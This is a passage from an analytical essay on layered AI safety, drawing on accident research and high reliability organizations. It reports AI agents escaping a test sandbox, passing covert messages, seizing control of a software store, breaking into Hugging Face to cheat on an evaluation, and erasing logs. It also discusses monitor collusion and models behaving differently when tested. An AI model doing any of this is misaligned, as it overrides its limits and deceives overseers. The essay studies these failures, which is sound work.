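Three of the techniques are cheap because they fit into the way companies already train models. One trains a model on people's ratings of its output, as OpenAI was doing when it accidentally reversed the reward. Another uses ratings from an AI that follows written principles, and a third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that all three could fail under the same five conditions:

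- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early on to fake good behavior.
- Narrow training, for example on insecure computer code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging a piece of work turns out to be no easier than doing it.
- Good behavior in training does not carry over to new situations.

The two techniques that involve AI supervisors could also fail if AI systems collude. A company that used all three techniques would therefore have much less protection than three independent techniques would provide.

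More expensive techniques do better, although the scoring is not entirely consistent. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into parts for AI systems to solve, and developers train a stronger system on the results. Dung and Mai's table lists no problems with deception or collusion for this technique, but they conclude in the text that it may be prone to both. It therefore has either two failure modes or four. They recommend it as one of the two techniques with the fewest, but with four it would have more than some of the alternatives.

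Dung and Mai also suggest combining AI debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, with representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. By their scoring, representation engineering works in four of the five conditions where debate fails, and debate works in one of the two where representation engineering fails. Both fail only if good behavior in training does not carry over to new situations. Choosing layers this way is sensible, but it provides less redundancy than it seems to. If models learn early to fake good behavior, for instance, only debate would still work, and Dung and Mai know of no leading model trained with it.

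We can't get a value for β from their scores, because they count a technique as having a failure mode if there is a non-negligible chance that it would fail in that condition, which could mean 2 percent or 90 percent. They also left out monitoring, safety testing and governance, which they regard as promising additional layers. Their analysis is a good argument against relying on several similar training methods, but we can't learn much from it about combining a training method with, say, strict information security.

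### Attackers look for the holes

*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) quotes Leveson's objection that the Swiss cheese model treats barriers as independent and leaves it partly to chance whether their holes line up. Chance is a reasonable assumption for worn valves and tired operators, but a poor one when an attacker is searching for a way through or a capable AI agent treats a safeguard as an obstacle to its task.

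Repeated attempts make it much more likely that an attacker will get past safeguards. If safeguards let through 0.5 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries a hundred times has about a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Bengio and colleagues report that filters and monitors prevent many unintentional harms but are less dependable against attacks designed to defeat them. One project collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

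An AI agent could also create a shared cause of failure that the designers did not build in. If one AI system monitors another, the two might collude, and the monitor would then fail when the other system misbehaved.

Defenders of layering can partly answer this argument, because each failed attempt gives a company a chance to notice the attacker and close the account, which the calculation above ignores. Layers also appear to be getting better. Bengio and colleagues present developers' own figures showing that the success rate of prompt injection attacks, which try to take over a model through the text it reads, fell across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained fairly high. But failed attempts help only if somebody watches for them and responds. A developer also can't assume that a safeguard's failure rate measured on ordinary users will hold for someone trying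 to beat it.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

System safety, the engineering approach associated with Leveson, treats safety as a property of the whole system rather than its parts. This leads to a deeper objection to the Swiss cheese model, which attributes accidents to failed defenses. Accidents can also happen when every part works as specified, as probably happened to the *Mars Polar Lander*.

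*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI. One of its examples is a model that American health care providers used to pick out patients who needed extra care. The model used patients' past medical costs as a measure of how sick they were. Less is spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs, an error that a model can make even if it predicts costs very accurately. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would introduce it.

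A component can also be safe in one system and dangerous in another. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX 8 was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. But the airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Similarly, a model's good score on a safety test is limited evidence that it will be safe after somebody connects it to new tools.

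Kroll and colleagues therefore regard most current AI safety work, including alignment training, filters and red teaming, as work on components. They also think that multiplying the failure probabilities of separate components gives a false sense of control. The beta factor corrects for shared causes but doesn't solve this problem, because an estimate that a safeguard misses 10 percent of dangerous events covers only the kinds of event that somebody thought to test. If nobody foresaw a hazard, every safeguard may miss it, so the chance of joint failure could be close to 100 percent however many safeguards there are.

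System safety engineers begin with the losses they want to prevent, identify the states of the whole system that could lead to them, and then redesign the system or add controls. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of analysis among the methods researchers have tried on AI.

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins thinks such critics have misread Reason. In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), he answers Leveson's charge that the Swiss cheese model treats accidents as a row of dominoes, in which each failure causes the next. In Reason's model, if one barrier fails, the next will normally hold. Hopkins also notes that Reason did consider the wider system, since he traced failures back to decisions that managers had made years before. Hopkins concedes that barriers are often not fully independent but writes that "this is not the fault of the model".

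That is a fair defense of Reason, but it doesn't help people who use his model to argue that AI is safe, because their argument needs the layers to fail independently. The objection doesn't make layers useless. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found the flaw in the health care model in 2019 by comparing patients' scores with how sick they were, and a company could make that kind of check one of its layers. But to choose that check, someone must first ask what harm the whole system could do, not only whether the model is accurate. Kroll and colleagues also work backward from disasters, so their evidence has the same gap that Perrow saw in accident investigations.

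### Is culture a slice?

The Center for AI Safety's paper lists safety culture as one layer alongside red teaming and other safeguards, but culture also affects how well people carry out all the other layers. A company in a hurry may give its red team less time, ignore more of the alarms from its monitors and postpone security fixes. Its safeguards then get worse together, and a diagram that draws them as separate slices doesn't show this shared cause.

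Suppose, as in the earlier example, that five independent safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time. Removing one makes a joint failure ten times as likely, while a weak culture that doubles the failure rate of all five makes it 32 times as likely. If 5 percent of the failures share a cause, removing one safeguard raises the risk of a joint failure by less than 2 percent, while the weak culture roughly doubles it.

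Reason's later work supports this view. Hopkins reproduces the fuller of two diagrams from Reason's 1997 book, which shows the defenses across the top and a triangle below them. The triangle contains local workplace conditions and, at a deeper level, the organization, so the organization is beneath the slices and is not one of them. Larouzee and Le Coze write that Reason turned to safety culture after this version. Bengio and colleagues similarly place risk governance, which includes dividing responsibilities and protecting whistleblowers, at the core of risk management.

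Culture can still work as a last layer of defense. On an aircraft carrier, a sailor who halts flight operations stops an accident that other defenses have missed, and an employee who objects to a release could do the same. But culture also determines how good the earlier layers are, so anyone who counts it as one more independent layer will overestimate the protection.

### A picture or a calculation?

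Reason accepted that no experiment could refute the Swiss cheese model, and said he had never intended it to be scientific in that sense. Larouzee and Le Coze think the model is still valuable because it gives engineers, managers and regulators a picture they can discuss together. They credit it with helping to move attention from the person who made the last mistake to the organization around that person. They also suggest that some critics had alternatives to sell, though Reason also earned consulting income from his ideas.

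Provan and Rae, two safety researchers, discussed the paper on their podcast *The Safety of Work*, and their episode notes call Reason's defense "the worst excuse possible" for an academic to give. That seems harsh if people use the picture to start a conversation about what might go wrong. The criticism is more reasonable when a developer uses the picture to claim that a powerful system is safe enough to release, because that claim is about probability and needs evidence that the safeguards do not fail together.

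The Swiss cheese diagram is less clear than its popularity suggests. In 2005, Thomas Perneger showed it, without explanation, to health professionals who were comfortable using it. Larouzee and Le Coze report that most understood that a slice was a barrier and a hole was a failure, but only about half understood that the arrow through the holes led to harm, and only 30 percent identified an active error as one of the holes. Most agreed that closing a hole would make the system safer, but few thought that adding a barrier would, though that is the main lesson AI developers have taken from the model.

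## Do AI companies work like high reliability organizations, and could they?

Some of the best evidence on how an AI company handles warnings comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing AI agents for hacking ability when they escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for ways to cheat on the test. Nobody had told them to do this, but the company had several chances to stop them.

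### Six weeks of warnings

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent had reached the internet without permission and was using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents. On June 27, a security alert led on-call staff to similar behavior. OpenAI's technical report says the staff traced the alert to a hacking evaluation and worked out that its agents were passing messages through a shared software store. The staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

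On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the store. Staff investigated the next day and found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and the evaluations resumed on July 7. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, even though on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier.

The agents were back on the internet within a day or so, and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. When Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's own data was affected. OpenAI did not realize that its agents might be responsible until July 20, after a further alert.

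As with the Davis-Besse memo before Three Mile Island, part of the organization had the warning, but the people deciding whether to continue did not. Giving junior staff the power to stop work, as aircraft carriers do, might not have been enough, because the on-call staff saw no need to stop. Reluctance to simplify, one of the five HRO habits, is closer to what was missing. Staff treated a new kind of behavior as a familiar kind of security fault, fixed the fault and restarted the tests.

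OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. It ran them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate doesn't cover the monitoring system it had in July, and the company used hindsight to improve its monitoring during the investigation. The June 27 alert also shows that a timely warning is of little use if the people who receive it let the run continue.

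After the incident, OpenAI published its technical report, and two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation on the same day. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI also promised clearer rules about which teams must respond to a misbehaving model, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

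OpenAI's new rule for its most severe alerts comes close to aircraft carrier practice. Once the system pages responders, they have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas the engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had to show that it was unsafe. OpenAI aims to send the page within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, so responders could pause it about an hour after detection. That would have been fast enough in July, when about a day passed between the agents' discovery of Hugging Face users' credentials and the break-in.

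However, the rule might not have changed the June 27 decision. Staff already knew the alert was real. If OpenAI had classed it as severe, the rule would have called for a pause, but in August the company was still working out which behaviors count as severe.

### Pressure to ship and freedom to object

OpenAI's account mostly describes a failure of communication, while some of its employees describe pressure to move fast. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed top executives months before the incident to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

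These employees described a missing safeguard, and OpenAI later named gaps in monitoring as one reason for the incident. Perrow pointed out about the Davis-Besse memo that it is easy to pick out the one warning that came true. His caution applies less here because the employees were not reporting one odd event among thousands.

David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's main safety policy and oversaw safety reports on 12 major launches, resigned in the autumn and argued publicly that AI companies should learn from HROs such as nuclear plants, which use layers of backup and slow, careful planning. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his view that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer works for more capable systems. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more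 with outside testers and making sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage.

OpenAI then had a dispute over whether its staff could still speak freely. Around the start of October it fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they allege OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information.

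Whoever is right, the firings could discourage people from reporting problems. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that staff could disagree openly before the firings, which is evidence in the company's favor. They also write that former colleagues are now afraid to speak because nobody knows which conduct is grounds for dismissal. Aviation's reporting system avoids this problem by publishing the limits of its protection, so pilots know in advance what it covers.

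OpenAI has also split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models and moved the work on biology and cybersecurity into the teams that build the systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives a reasonable case for the change. A central team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them, and analysts who sit with the engineers may see more. But those analysts may lose some independence. Barkett and colleagues note that NASA's safety engineers reported to the same managers who were under pressure to launch. The events of May to July support putting analysts with the engineers, since the knowledge existed but wasn't passed on, though the ignored emails are a reason to keep analysts independent.

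Some evidence points the other way. Korbak and colleagues mention a petition on pacing AI development that 394 OpenAI employees signed, so concern about speed extends beyond a few people who left. Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of its Astra model around the end of September after the model failed the company's own safety tests. A later version was out by November. OpenAI gave something up by stopping the launch and by pausing training, but it made both decisions while regulators and reporters were watching, so they are weaker evidence of what it would do when nobody outside knows about a problem.

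### Drift or learning?

Evidence on other companies is thinner. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) rated the documents in which twelve companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Eight scored 10 percent or less on risk culture. These ratings cover only what companies have written down, and their conduct can be better or worse. OpenAI, for instance, already had an AI safety incident response plan in July 2026.

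Barkett and colleagues try to explain how a company can have such plans and still fail. From *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, they draw four mechanisms by which organizations drift toward disaster:

- **Production pressure** makes safety work look like an obstacle, until the people urging caution have to prove their case.
- **False assurance from prior success** leads people to treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
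- **Structural secrecy** arises from the ordinary division of labor, which keeps information from the people who could act on it.
- **Erosion of independent oversight** sets in when a regulator and a company cooperate so closely that the regulator stops checking. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on the 737 MAX that the Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to oversee.

They find all four in AI development. The Hugging Face incident is a good example of structural secrecy, and the emails to OpenAI's executives suggest production pressure. False assurance may have played a part on June 27, after the agents' messages had caused no obvious harm for a month, but nobody has published the on-call staff's reasons. The fourth mechanism fits less well because AI companies have never had strong outside oversight that could erode. The incident is also not a clear case of normalization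 of deviance, because the leaders who let the tests resume did not know about the message board and so could not have grown used to it.

Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that the cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure. They also point out that people in AI are much more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing were at a similar stage. They think awareness is not enough while the structure stays the same, but admit that this is hard to verify.

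The evidence so far fits both drift and learning. One proposed test would distinguish them using the revision histories of companies' safety policies. If companies are learning, the changes should follow new information about safety, and the thresholds that trigger action should become clearer or stricter, whereas drift should produce changes that follow competitors' moves and make the language more permissive. Researchers could start now, since many of the documents are public.

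The test would be useful but hard to interpret. A rival's release of a much stronger model increases competition but also provides new information about what AI can do, so a revision that follows could support either explanation. A company might also relax a rule because the danger turned out to be smaller than it had feared. And a study of policies would miss failures in practice, such as leaving monitors off a set of evaluations.

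### How far does the comparison carry over?

In *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023), David Manheim discusses the challenges of creating a safety culture in AI. Comparing AI companies with the organizations the Berkeley researchers studied reveals several such challenges.

Those organizations ran technology that changed slowly. An aircraft carrier's crew changes constantly, but newcomers learn to land much the same aircraft with the same equipment. At an AI company, even staff who stay may find that habits they learned on one model are out of date by the next. The model that did most to cause the Hugging Face incident was a research prototype that had been in training only since May or June, and OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on models that write code for its own staff.

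HROs also get frequent feedback. A carrier crew finds out within seconds whether it set the braking engines correctly. AI companies are in some ways better off, because they can record nearly everything a model does and search the records later. OpenAI reviewed millions of these records after the incident. But they are less trustworthy than a gauge on a reactor. OpenAI found that models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their logs to hide their cheating. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports Robinson's warning that models are getting better at detecting tests and may behave differently once in use.

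Stopping is easier for an AI company than for most HROs, at least early on. A reactor needs cooling after it shuts down, and aircraft over a carrier eventually run out of fuel, but a company can halt a test or a training run and lose only time and money. Stopping becomes harder once an agent has acted outside the test. During the July incident, agents based on a different model found credentials that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the software store. Ending the first agents' run would not have removed those credentials. A stop rule is therefore most useful in the days when the warnings are still ambiguous, although people are least inclined to use it then.

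The largest difference between AI companies and HROs may be in their external conditions, which copying an HRO's internal habits would not change. A nuclear plant such as Diablo Canyon has a regulator that can order it to close. The navy and the air traffic control system had no rivals that might win their customers if they slowed down. An AI company that pauses gives its competitors time to catch up, and in the United States it mostly decides for itself whether a pause is necessary.

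### Can good management make up for missing knowledge?

Another objection is that AI companies lack knowledge that no management practice can supply. Nuclear operators could follow good procedures because physicists understood reactors. Nobody yet knows how to train a highly capable model so that it reliably behaves as people intend. Even Robinson, who wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants, says the industry has not properly defined this problem. On this view, a company could follow every procedure and still build something dangerous, much as the operators at Three Mile Island followed their training and made the accident worse.

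One reply is that companies don't always use the knowledge they have. OpenAI could have avoided the break-in in July without a scientific breakthrough, because one team had seen the behavior in May and the company had monitors that it could have switched on. OpenAI later found that its agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran them with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. It had a good reason to leave some safeguards off, since the evaluation was meant to measure what the models could do without them, but it could have read the models' reasoning without spoiling the measurement.

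How a company is organized also affects what it does when it reaches the limits of its knowledge. An AI company has far more reason than the staff at Diablo Canyon to assume that its system can fail in ways nobody has worked out. A well-run company can at least decline to give a model more computing power or wider access until somebody can explain the model's behavior.

These replies are convincing for accidents that give visible warnings. They are weaker if a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, because there may then be no anomaly to report. Monitors could have caught OpenAI's agents because the agents wrote down much of what they were planning, but that advantage may be shrinking. Before OpenAI fired him, Korbak had been working out why the written reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI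 systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The 30-minute rule depends on an alert, and management cannot replace the technical work needed to produce one.

### Outside checks

By late 2026 outsiders had begun to check some of this work from inside the companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

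Such evaluators could help with the problem OpenAI had in July, because someone with wide access and no product to ship might hear about a strange observation from one team and ask another team's leaders about it. Comparing them to bank examiners overstates their power, though. A bank examiner's power comes from the law, while METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators who don't depend on the developer for access or funding. Their model is the US agency that investigates air crashes, which is independent of both the airlines and their regulator and publishes its findings in full.

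The American government has so far relied on promises. Japan Today reports that leading AI executives, at a White House meeting at the end of September, committed themselves to internal controls and outside analysts as an alternative to government rules. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, a month before the January 31, 2027 deadline for minimum standards for internal controls. The accord is voluntary, so it gives no one the kind of power a nuclear regulator has to shut down a plant that fails an inspection.

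Both kinds of check also depend on employees being willing to talk to outsiders. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI fired him, and about six weeks later it gave METR and three other groups access to the company. Its staff will have to judge how freely they can speak to these groups.
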